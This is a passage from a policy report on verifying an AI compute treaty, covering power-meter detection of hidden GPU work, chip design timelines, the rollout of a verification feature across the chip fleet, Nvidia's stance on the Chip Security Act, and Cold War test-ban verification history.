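The team demonstrated that a power meter could miss hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity, even when the verifier knew the number format of the declared work. Their worst-case limit on hidden work was 116% of capacity, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster format than declared work. If the verifier also re-ran the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, the limit fell to 34%, but no method of checking the clock is ready to use. With further assumptions about the hidden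 work and the chip's overhead, the limit fell to 5.9%.

The measurements cover single chips. If the same 5.9% applied to 10,000 H100s running for a month, it would come to about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, more than the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

### Fitting meters to existing machines

Current clamps have a great advantage over on-chip meters because they don't require redesigning the chip. A technician can close a clamp around a cable without cutting it. The verifier can buy and test its own clamps and, as with network taps, could fit them to chips already in service.

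It is less clear how far this extends beyond the H200 NVL. The H200 NVL is a plug-in card with its own power cable, but Kimpson's probe still missed the current that reaches the card through its server slot. Many accelerators in large clusters instead sit on shared boards and have no separate cable to clamp. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect that a regulator would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

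Neither H200 study gives a price for its equipment, per chip or per rack, so the cost of a large installation is still a guess. At two bytes per reading, sampling 100,000 accelerators at Kimpson's rate would produce about 40 gigabytes of data a second, so a small computer beside each probe would have to summarise the readings. Metering whole racks or buildings would take far fewer instruments.

Researchers have used power and electromagnetic signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, so a verifier's probe could also be used for spying. This gives the prover a reason to prefer a lower sampling rate, which should reduce that risk and reduces accuracy only slightly. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still scored about 95% with 38,000 readings a second, less than a hundredth of the original rate.

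Both H200 experiments used a GPU hosted by Amodo, whose Side Channel Cloud gives researchers access to GPUs fitted with sensors. According to *ISL*, a page from the research training programme MATS, fellows can use the platform and add equipment to it. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* describes such a setup, with an oscilloscope on the power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Researchers can run a model and read the sensors from the same program. Both teams have published their recordings, so people without an H200 can look for new ways to disguise a workload.

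### A reason to look closer

For now, an alarm from a power meter could justify a closer inspection but not an accusation. Inspectors could then request the records for that period and re-run a sample of the tapped traffic, as in Cankaya's design. The meter would be most useful for accelerators declared idle, because they leave no records to sample and the monitor rarely misclassified idle accelerators.

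Before a treaty relied on such alarms, researchers would need to repeat the H200 experiments on other chips, especially those without their own power cables, and on real racks with an external meter. They would also need to test a much wider range of workloads. Kimpson's declared workloads all came from one model with 168 million parameters, whereas a commercial site might serve hundreds of far larger models under constantly changing demand. Each new kind of workload would need its own supervised recordings, and nobody has yet measured how quickly the recording work or the number of false alarms would grow as more kinds were added.

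## Chip design cycles and the time to reach an installed fleet

A technician can fit a current clamp or a network tap to a machine that is already running, but a licensing block or a built-in guarantee processor can only be added in a new chip design. It then becomes useful to a treaty only gradually, as the new chips come to make up most of the world's computing power.

### From architecture to a working server

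Chipmakers rarely publish their schedules. *Part II*, the engineering part of the flexHEG report (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), cites sources saying that a major change to Nvidia's architecture takes three years from design to rollout. The table splits those three years into stages, but the split is only illustrative because the stages overlap and vary from chip to chip.

| Stage | What happens | Rough time | What engineers can still add |
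|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the main blocks and the paths between them | 6 months | Anything, including an interlock |
| Logic design and verification | They write the circuits as code and test them in simulation | 15 months | A self-contained security block, in the early months |
| Physical design and tape-out | They lay out the transistors and wires and send the design to the factory | 3 months | Small corrections |
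| First silicon | The factory makes sample chips and engineers test them | 6 months | Firmware; perhaps a changed package |
| Re-spin, if the samples have serious faults | Engineers correct the design and the factory makes new masks | 3–6 months extra | Small corrections |
| Volume production | Factories make, package and test the chips in large numbers | 6 months | Firmware; parts on the circuit board |
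| Installation | Customers put the chips into data centers | Several months more | Firmware, a new network card, taps, an enclosure |

Firmware can change at any stage, even after sale, if the chip accepts updates signed by its maker. The usual exception is the first code the chip runs at startup, which the factory writes permanently into the silicon.

How late engineers can add a security block depends on which other circuits it affects. A self-contained root of trust needs some space, power and a connection to the startup circuits, so it might still fit during logic design. An interlock sits in the data path, and Petrie's 10,000 off-switch blocks would sit among the arithmetic circuits. Both would affect the timing of surrounding circuits, so engineers would need to plan for them from the start. After tape-out, any new block requires new masks, the patterned plates that factories use to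 print circuits.

Work on a separate security chip inside the accelerator's package could start later, because another team could design it in parallel, though the accelerator would still need a connection for it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. A more complicated package would compete for scarce packaging capacity.

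Retrofits avoid most of this schedule, but they may still need Nvidia's help. Petrie and Aarne point out that each tray in Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be free for a verification device. Such a device could read the GPU's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing so.

Designing a leading-edge chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a full set of masks costs tens of millions. For a successful product, delay can cost far more. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that buyers spent about $23 billion on Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025. A late security block that forced a re-spin and delayed the chip by three months would have postponed sales on that scale, though Nvidia could have sold more of its older chips in the meantime. Nvidia did have a re-spin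 in 2024, when it changed a Blackwell mask to raise the share of working chips, and it still recorded its first Blackwell sales before the end of that year.

### Nvidia's sequence from Hopper to Rubin

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia first sold the H100 in the third quarter of 2022 and the B200 nine quarters later, in the last quarter of 2024. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin chips, but Epoch AI had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. The gap between Blackwell and Rubin was therefore at least seven quarters, which puts new generations roughly two years apart.

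Confidential computing has expanded at the same pace. Nvidia took about four years to go from protecting a single GPU with Hopper to protecting a rack of 72 with Rubin, even though customers wanted the feature and Hopper already had the basic circuits. Between generations, Nvidia only partially extended protection to eight-GPU Hopper servers, and encrypted links did not arrive until Blackwell.

A company that needs three years to design a chip and releases one every two years has to start each generation before the previous one goes on sale. If a treaty adopted in December 2026 required a major change, the first chips with that change would arrive around the end of 2029. A team that missed that generation might have to wait two more years. Smaller changes could come sooner, in a mid-generation update such as the B300, which followed the B200 by two quarters.

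### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open roots of trust, are another measure of how long security hardware takes. According to Ansari, Petrie and colleagues recommend such designs for flexHEG's guarantee processor. OpenTitan is a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into their own processors.

OpenTitan has been in development since 2018, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025), and its backers launched it publicly in 2019. In May 2024, Nuvoton (2024), the Taiwanese company that makes the chip, announced that Google planned to use it in Chromebooks. Google announced the start of production fabrication in February 2025 (*Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon*, 2025). It planned to have the laptops on sale later that year, but did not announce that the chip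 was shipping in production until March 2026 (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). Google expects to deploy the chip in its data centers later in 2026.

OpenTitan therefore took about eight years from first work to sale, of which production and shipping took at most 13 months. Much of the rest went into design and testing, and the project now runs more than 40,000 tests every night. A treaty chip could reuse some of this work, so eight years is probably a pessimistic estimate for one. But OpenTitan is a small chip that its developers control completely, and fitting a new block into another company's accelerator would add constraints they never faced.

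Security work on the OpenTitan chip continued after it shipped. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes ongoing laboratory tests, with Google and the nonprofit lowRISC, for weaknesses in the chip, which is already in Chromebooks. A treaty verifier would want such results before relying on the hardware, and some fixes might have to wait for a new version. Changing algorithms can also mean waiting for a new chip. The first OpenTitan chip can check its firmware with quantum-resistant, hash-based signatures, but Google is leaving lattice cryptography to the second generation.

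Caliptra has a more direct route into accelerators. Microsoft announced it in 2022, in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, as a joint project with AMD, Google and Nvidia, intended for CPUs, GPUs and accelerators. In *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in the processors, networking chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centers. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project, released version 2.1 of the design in October 2025.

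It is harder to tell when Caliptra reached customers. CHIPS Alliance lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips, and reports "widespread adoption" in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage. This is weaker evidence than a named product with a sale date. Caliptra also establishes only what a chip is and which firmware it runs. For a treaty meter or licence check, chipmakers would have to add further circuits and connect them to the parts of the accelerator being measured or controlled.

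### Is AI shortening the schedule?

AI tools are probably helping engineers write circuit code and tests, but there is little public evidence of shorter chip schedules in 2026. AMD is adopting Anthropic's Claude across its engineering and product development teams, as part of a collaboration that mainly aims to speed up its software. The announcement gives no figure for time saved on a chip.

It is too early to tell from the chips themselves whether AI speeds up chip design. If a major design takes three years, engineers began work on the chips that shipped in 2026 around 2023, with much weaker AI tools. The shorter gap before Rubin is therefore poor evidence that AI sped up its design. Any large effect of today's tools on early design work would first appear in products around 2028 or 2029.

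AI would also speed up some stages more than others. In the illustrative schedule above, the work before samples arrive takes 24 months. If AI halved that, a three-year project would take two years. Even if AI made the design work instantaneous, sample chips and volume production would still take a year.

### The CNAS estimate

The most widely used forecast comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security for on-chip governance in 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, the same study estimates that wide deployment would take a further four years.

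The 18-month figure looks short beside Nvidia's three years for a major change and OpenTitan's eight. CNAS justifies it on the grounds that current AI chips already contain many of the necessary parts. It also proposes starting with firmware, then making chips tamper-evident, and working towards tamper-proof chips in later generations. Eighteen months seems plausible for hardening an existing security processor, but not for a new interlock.

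Nearly three years after CNAS published its estimate in January 2024, no chipmaker has announced a governance chip. This does not refute the estimate, which assumes serious work by leading firms, but it means the four years should not be counted from 2024.

### How fast new chips outweigh old ones

The other four years can be tested against sales data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. Growth has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

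Suppose that this growth continues, every new chip carries the verification feature from a certain day, and no old chips retire. If sales have doubled every nine months for long enough, the total computing power ever sold doubles every nine months too. After t months the total is 2^(t/9) times what it was at the start. The old chips still provide the original amount, so the share with the feature is

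1 − 2^(−t/9).

This gives 1 − 2^(−1.33) ≈ 60% after 12 months, 84% after two years and 94% after three. The result passes 95% after about 39 months. Epoch AI's figures support the 12-month result. They show total capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate chips less than a year old provide 1 − 1/2.6 ≈ 62% of the total.

The formula also roughly matches Nvidia's shifts between chip generations. The Hopper and Blackwell rows in the table come from adding up Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales since the start of 2022, counting each generation's first quarter of sales as part of its first year. Each of the last three rows changes one assumption.

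| Case | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with nine-month doubling | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Hopper and later chips, actual sales | 50% | 88% | 96% |
| Blackwell chips, actual sales | 54% | – | – |
| Sales stop growing on the first day | 48% | 65% | 73% |
| Chips enter service six months after sale | 37% | 75% | 90% |
| Only Nvidia adds the feature | 36% | 51% | 56% |

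Blackwell fell short of 60% partly because Nvidia kept selling Hopper chips alongside it. Blackwell made up only 41% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the chip's first quarter, and 95% three quarters later. The Hopper figures are a little high, because they leave out chips sold before 2022, and sales grew unusually fast in 2023.

Slower sales growth would reduce the share of capacity with the feature most in the later years. With a nine-month doubling time, all the chips sold so far equal about 13 months of sales at the current rate. If sales then stayed flat, the share after t months would be t/(t + 13), and more than a quarter of capacity would still lack the feature after three years. Retiring older chips would raise the share in every case. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* considers the effect of retirements on total capacity small while sales grow quickly, but they would matter more if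 growth slowed.

The six-month delay in the table is an assumption. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag of several months between when chips are sold and when a company such as OpenAI can use them.

Uneven adoption is a bigger problem than any of these delays. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide most of the rest. The last row assumes that Nvidia's share stays at 60%. A feature that only Nvidia adopted could not cover much more than that, however long the parties waited.

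Even the worldwide share would be misleading for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. If none of it had the feature, the worldwide share could still reach about 84% after three years (0.9 × 94%), but American inspectors could not use the feature to verify anything in China. Chinese firms would need to develop their own version on their own schedule. That version might then spread quickly, because Epoch AI's rough estimates show that the total computing power of the chips Huawei sold almost tripled from 2024 to 2025.

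With those exceptions, CNAS's estimate of four years for deployment is reasonable, and slightly cautious if every chipmaker takes part. Petrie and Aarne cite a similar figure from Epoch AI, whose investigation suggests that a chip generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If leading firms started work in December 2026 and took the 18 months to four years that CNAS expects, the first chips would go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. According to the formula, they would make up 95% of capacity between late 2031 and early 2034.

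### The chips that remain

At a 95% share, the remaining 5% would be the entire fleet that existed when the feature arrived. Growth reduces the old chips' share of the total without removing any of them. The accounting test, C − V < L, depends on the absolute amount of unverified computing, so it gets no easier to pass as growth raises the percentage.

By early 2026 that fleet already had a total capacity equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 1% of that capacity, or 150,000 H100 equivalents, could perform 10^25 operations in about two days. Older chips would use more electricity and might be harder to connect into one large cluster, but a state that wanted to break a treaty could accept both drawbacks.

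The typical Nvidia chip probably lasts three to six years, according to Epoch AI. If the first chips with the feature went on sale at the end of 2030, some chips sold without it just before then could still be running in 2036. While those older chips were still in use, inspectors would have to monitor them with taps and clamps or confirm that their owners had switched them off.

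## What chipmakers say and what moves them

A built-in verification feature will spread only if accelerator designers agree to include it. Even a change that needs no new silicon usually needs the chipmaker's help, because a chip accepts only firmware its maker has signed. Nvidia matters most because it supplies most of the world's AI computing power. Its public record concerns location checks for export controls, and its position on them changed considerably between 2025 and 2026.

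### From "no kill switches" to compulsory software

In May 2025, Rep. Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster wanted rules to check that exported chips stayed where their licences allowed, and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsored that month, called for location checks but not for blocking startup.

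In July, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The tracking bill appears to have fuelled the regulator's concerns, according to Transformer. Nvidia replied with a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." It denied that its chips contained such functions and argued that they would be a bad idea. (A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely.)

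Meanwhile, Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), was lobbying against the bill. In July 2025 it joined other industry bodies in asking Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and to review their feasibility first. In December, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional fleet-monitoring software for customers. Three months later, the SIA called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

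Foster described Nvidia's view differently in an interview with MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the bill's measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

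This is one person's recollection, and Foster wants the bill to pass. It is still plausible, because engineers had already demonstrated timed pings on an H100. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Foster's account does not flatly contradict the SIA, because Nvidia might be able to add a feature that other SIA members could not, and a check that works on honest customers might fail against an owner determined to defeat it.

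Political pressure then grew quickly. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that Congress had become more likely to tighten chip controls after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026)). On November 30, Nvidia began requiring companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence. The software had existed for about a year, so politics explains the timing better than any technical advance.

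### Huang's testimony

In 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 1, 2026, he admitted to House committees in a private session that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" (PBS News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*). Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025 (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

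Huang's written statement promoted Fleet Intelligence, but supporting a company's own tool falls short of supporting a legal mandate. NVIDIA made a similar distinction in its November announcement. It explicitly backed legislation on remote access to chips, but on smuggling it said only that it looked forward to working with Congress.

Senators had reason to be sceptical of any change in Nvidia's position, because the company had lobbied in 2025 to remove an earlier export measure from the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks complained at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting that measure and now claimed to support it.

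### How the Chip Security Act became easier to accept

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025)). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire expects the chip bills to become law by the end of 2026. Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4.

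The version proposed in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), is much milder than the industry's complaints suggest. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a ping-based check, a periodic audit or a trusted company's statement that all the chips are accounted for. The amendment would not direct the department to require a kill switch, a location-based lock or any physical change to the chip for location checks. The department could also waive the rules if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

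Stronger protection would come later, if at all. The department would have two years to study improvements, including ways to prevent tampering, and up to two more years to require them. If the amendment's terms became law in December 2026, chipmakers might not have to meet those requirements until December 2030.

The original bill allowed only 180 days for the first stage. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which is likely but unproven. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company with advance notice could move chips before the auditors arrive.

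### What a chipmaker could lose

Lost sales in China are a weaker reason to resist than they were in 2025. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Faisal reports that it earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. That is about a tenth of spending on the B300 alone in the third quarter of 2025. One of the bills attached to the defence bill would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whether or not the chips could report their location.

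Customers elsewhere are a bigger concern, because the Act would cover chips exported to any foreign country. A government that suspects American surveillance might buy from Huawei instead. Transformer notes that Huawei's chips lagged far behind in quality and scale, which limits the threat for now. But Nvidia's business depends on buyers trusting its hardware for years.

The direct cost of location checks is small. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is well above the $1 million IAPS estimated for a smaller early network, but even the upper figure would buy only about 420 accelerators. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to the export-control agency at $12 million through 2031. It gives no figure for building the mechanisms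 into chips, because the conditions of an export licence do not legally count as a mandate on industry.

Liability could matter more than any of these sums. Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know where its chips went. Much of the senators' questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to McGuire, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. Huang told the senators that he could not be held accountable for his customers' sales.

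Daily location data would make it much harder for companies to claim they didn't know their chips had been diverted. Under the June text, the government could also require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, and each report could later be used as evidence against a company that ignored it. But companies can no longer safely remain ignorant either. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) takes its title from a House Republican chair's judgment of Huang.

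The risk of delay depends on the mechanism. An IAPS estimate cited by Transformer suggests chipmakers could add pings through firmware in as little as six months. Adding a meter or licensing block could delay a new chip and postpone billions of dollars in sales, so chipmakers have good reason to keep such features out of a nearly finished design.

### The security objection

If a signed message could switch off any accelerator of a certain model, anyone who stole the signing key, or forced the chipmaker to use it, could shut down data centers around the world. Guarding the buildings would not protect their owners, and a single flaw in the switch would affect every chip of that model at once. Customers who cannot read Nvidia's firmware would also have to trust the company that a location check did nothing else.

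A foreign buyer might doubt that the demands would stop at location checks, since Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. That law would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to pass a licence check before it could connect. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early draft of the Chip Security Act avoided kill switches but left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, for a later study.

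Supporters of location checks reply that a ping needs no backdoor or kill switch. The data the chip is processing stay private, and the owner can record every message that leaves the building.

A treaty mechanism would also differ from a backdoor, which is useful to a spy because the chip's owner does not know about it. The treaty mechanism would have to be public, because neither government would rely on a design it could not inspect. Nvidia makes a version of this argument for Fleet Intelligence's open-source agent.

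This reply deals well with secrecy but not with stolen keys, and it leaves the kill switch in place even if everyone can inspect it. Nvidia's objection is therefore strong against expiring licences and Petrie's off-switch blocks, which are meant to stop chips, but weak against pings, attestations and passive network taps, which cannot stop them. A treaty that used only the latter three would avoid the most serious danger, though governments would have to respond to violations themselves.

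### What a chipmaker could gain

Permission to export is probably chipmakers' strongest incentive to cooperate. The original *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) suggested that security mechanisms could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. The June 2026 version would have the Commerce Department report on whether to loosen export controls for chips with such mechanisms.

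This became more valuable on November 16, 2026, when the US government began requiring licences to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers two weeks later. Richard Rudometkin, the sales executive at International Computer Concepts who was willing to adopt the tool, had a mixed view of the new rules, telling Martin they were "another hurdle" for honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks. Tracking is attractive to a seller in that position if it shortens the wait for a licence.

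Chipmakers also profit from confidential computing, which gives them a reason to improve attestation and the protection of model weights with or without a treaty. But customers who buy it to keep outsiders away from their work may not welcome foreign inspectors, and chipmakers have to consider those customers first.

### AMD, Intel, Google and Huawei

The other companies' views are harder to establish. AMD and Intel belong to the SIA, but membership is weak evidence of what either company thinks, as Nvidia's reported private comments show. Both companies have been clear, however, that they don't promise protection against the cheap memory attacks that forged attestations. A treaty would need a stronger promise, but cloud customers who trust their providers give AMD and Intel little reason to make one.

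Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centers to protect them from theft. Two sources described the practice to Reuters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This suggests that tracking is practical on a large scale, but Alphabet keeps the results, so the practice doesn't show whether the company would share them with a government.

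Huawei could win customers if buyers came to distrust American chips. Its success could also weaken the American rules, because the waiver in the June text applies when enough foreign chips without such mechanisms are on the market. A treaty covering both countries' chips would remove this advantage, but Huawei would need Beijing's permission, and probably its instructions, to open its hardware to American inspectors.

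### Why support for location checks may not extend to a treaty

Nvidia's statements in this dispute are about export controls and its customers' security. They do not commit the company to helping a foreign government verify a treaty, which would involve quite different demands.

| | Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | Treaty between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported chips, with none inside the United States | Declared chips in both countries |
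| Who receives the evidence | The US Commerce Department | The other government or an international body |
| What the evidence shows | Whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country | Where chips are and, for most terms, what they compute |
| Main opponent | Smugglers | A state that owns the machines |

The first row is a serious limitation, because China would mainly want to check data centers in the United States, where the Act would require nothing. The Act could still be useful, because it would let the Commerce Department record where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a treaty later. However, a Chinese inspector would not accept an American record without checking it.

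A treaty could also reduce a chipmaker's sales directly. Export controls stop some customers from buying accelerators, but a limit on training could lead even approved customers to buy fewer. An agreement that allowed only inference would threaten sales less, since companies would still need chips to serve existing models. A rule that made owners replace unverifiable hardware might even increase sales for a few years. Chipmakers therefore have reason to care as much about a treaty's terms as about the verification hardware, and a government that wanted their help would have to negotiate with them before settling either.

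## How long arms-control verification technology took

Some arms-control instruments took decades to enter service, and others never did. Engineers working on AI verification often take encouragement from faster Cold War projects. Amodo cites two that produced results within a few years: Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear explosions, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests on each other's territory.

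### Project Vela

American and Soviet scientists met in the late 1950s to discuss monitoring a test ban, but they disagreed along national lines about what the instruments could do (Barth, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, 1998). The Pentagon began the Vela program in September 1959. Its goals were to detect smaller explosions, distinguish them from earthquakes and develop methods of on-site inspection (National Research Council, *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring*, 1997).

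Spending on Vela Uniform, the part of Project Vela concerned with underground tests, rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of $66 million in the next. In *Vela Uniform*, Bates (1961) called the program the largest terrestrial science project in the country.

The Vela satellites took the least time to develop. The U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems* dates the joint programme to December 1960 and the spacecraft contract to November 1961. Engineers tested experimental detectors on other satellites before the first Vela pair launched on October 16, 1963, days after a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect. Even the least successful of the original satellites lasted ten times its six-month design life. The United States could monitor from orbit without another country's permission, so it could skip the joint trials that slowed later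 projects.

Underground tests were harder to monitor because a small one can look like an earthquake. The United States spent $202 million on seismology before 1970. The Pentagon's research agency budgeted about another $262 million, not adjusted for inflation, from 1970 to 1987. Its yearly seismology budget fell from $31 million to $8 million during the 1970s, then rose to $18 million by 1982.

### The 1988 joint experiment

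In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. They planned to check each other's tests mainly from abroad, by measuring seismic waves.

Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates the size of explosions in most other places. The formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska. In 1977, a US Air Force panel accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. The US government then accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

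As a remedy, the treaty called for the two sides to exchange data on explosions of known size. But the exchange depended on ratification, which some senators resisted because they doubted the measurements. The two sides did not exchange the data until 1988.

President Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the size of the explosion. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic estimates. Van der Vink and Paine reply that seismologists could have done about as well by calibrating their instruments and combining several kinds of wave. If Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor K, the combined uncertainty is

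K^(1/√Z).

Three methods with a factor of 2 would therefore give 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5, even before calibration.

The two governments settled the argument with a joint trial. At a summit in December 1987 they agreed to design one, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). They measured an explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and another in Kazakhstan on September 14. In Nevada, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140, the planned size. In another statement in the Reagan Library, issued after the second test, the White House still declared that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective.

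The trial helped end the deadlock. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance to get to know the American physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Ratification followed on December 11, 1990, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports.

By then the treaty had lost much of its purpose. The two countries had carried out almost 500 tests since they began observing it in 1976. The last Soviet test took place seven weeks before ratification, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion while the treaty was in force. The US inspection agency had expected the new procedures to cost an extra $100 million over three years (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

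Van der Vink and Paine blame politics for most of the delay. President Carter preferred a complete ban, while the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted no further limits. CORRTEX suited those two administrations because it works only at a site prepared in advance, so it could not help police a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote that some colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage.

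Paine was not neutral, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group that had agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986 to demonstrate seismic monitoring inside the Soviet Union (Cochran, 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*). But the US Congress's technology office also found in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods.

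### The test-ban network since 1996

Seismologists began preparing for a complete ban on nuclear tests long before diplomats agreed on one. An international expert group formed in 1976 and held its first joint trial in 1984, in which countries mainly exchanged measurements taken from their seismic recordings (Console, in *The GSE Story*). In a second trial, in 1991, they also exchanged the recordings themselves, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament. The third trial began running continuously in January 1995, and a permanent data center in Vienna took over its work in February 2000 (North and Stead, in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*).

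When the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, a prototype of its monitoring system was already working. The treaty calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The first of these facilities was certified in 2000 and the 300th in 2019. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* describes the remaining sites as the hardest, logistically and politically.

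By the end of 2025, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) had certified 293 monitoring stations and 14 laboratories, only seven more facilities than six years earlier. Work had not started on 13 stations, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In October 2026, the CTBTO certified another station, in Antarctica. Its builders prepared for several years and installed it in 20 days. The CTBTO certified it about seven months after it began sending data (University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*).

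From 1997 to 2025 the CTBTO's budgets totalled about $3.15 billion. Installing and upgrading stations took $558 million, or about $1.9 million for each of the 301 installed by mid-2025, and the rest went to running the system and other work (CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025)). Even so, the main seismic stations supplied data 88% of the time on average in 2024, below the required 98%, and much of the equipment is ageing.

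The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and only 35 of them had done so by August 2025. The network sends data to governments every day, but they cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

### Warheads and information barriers

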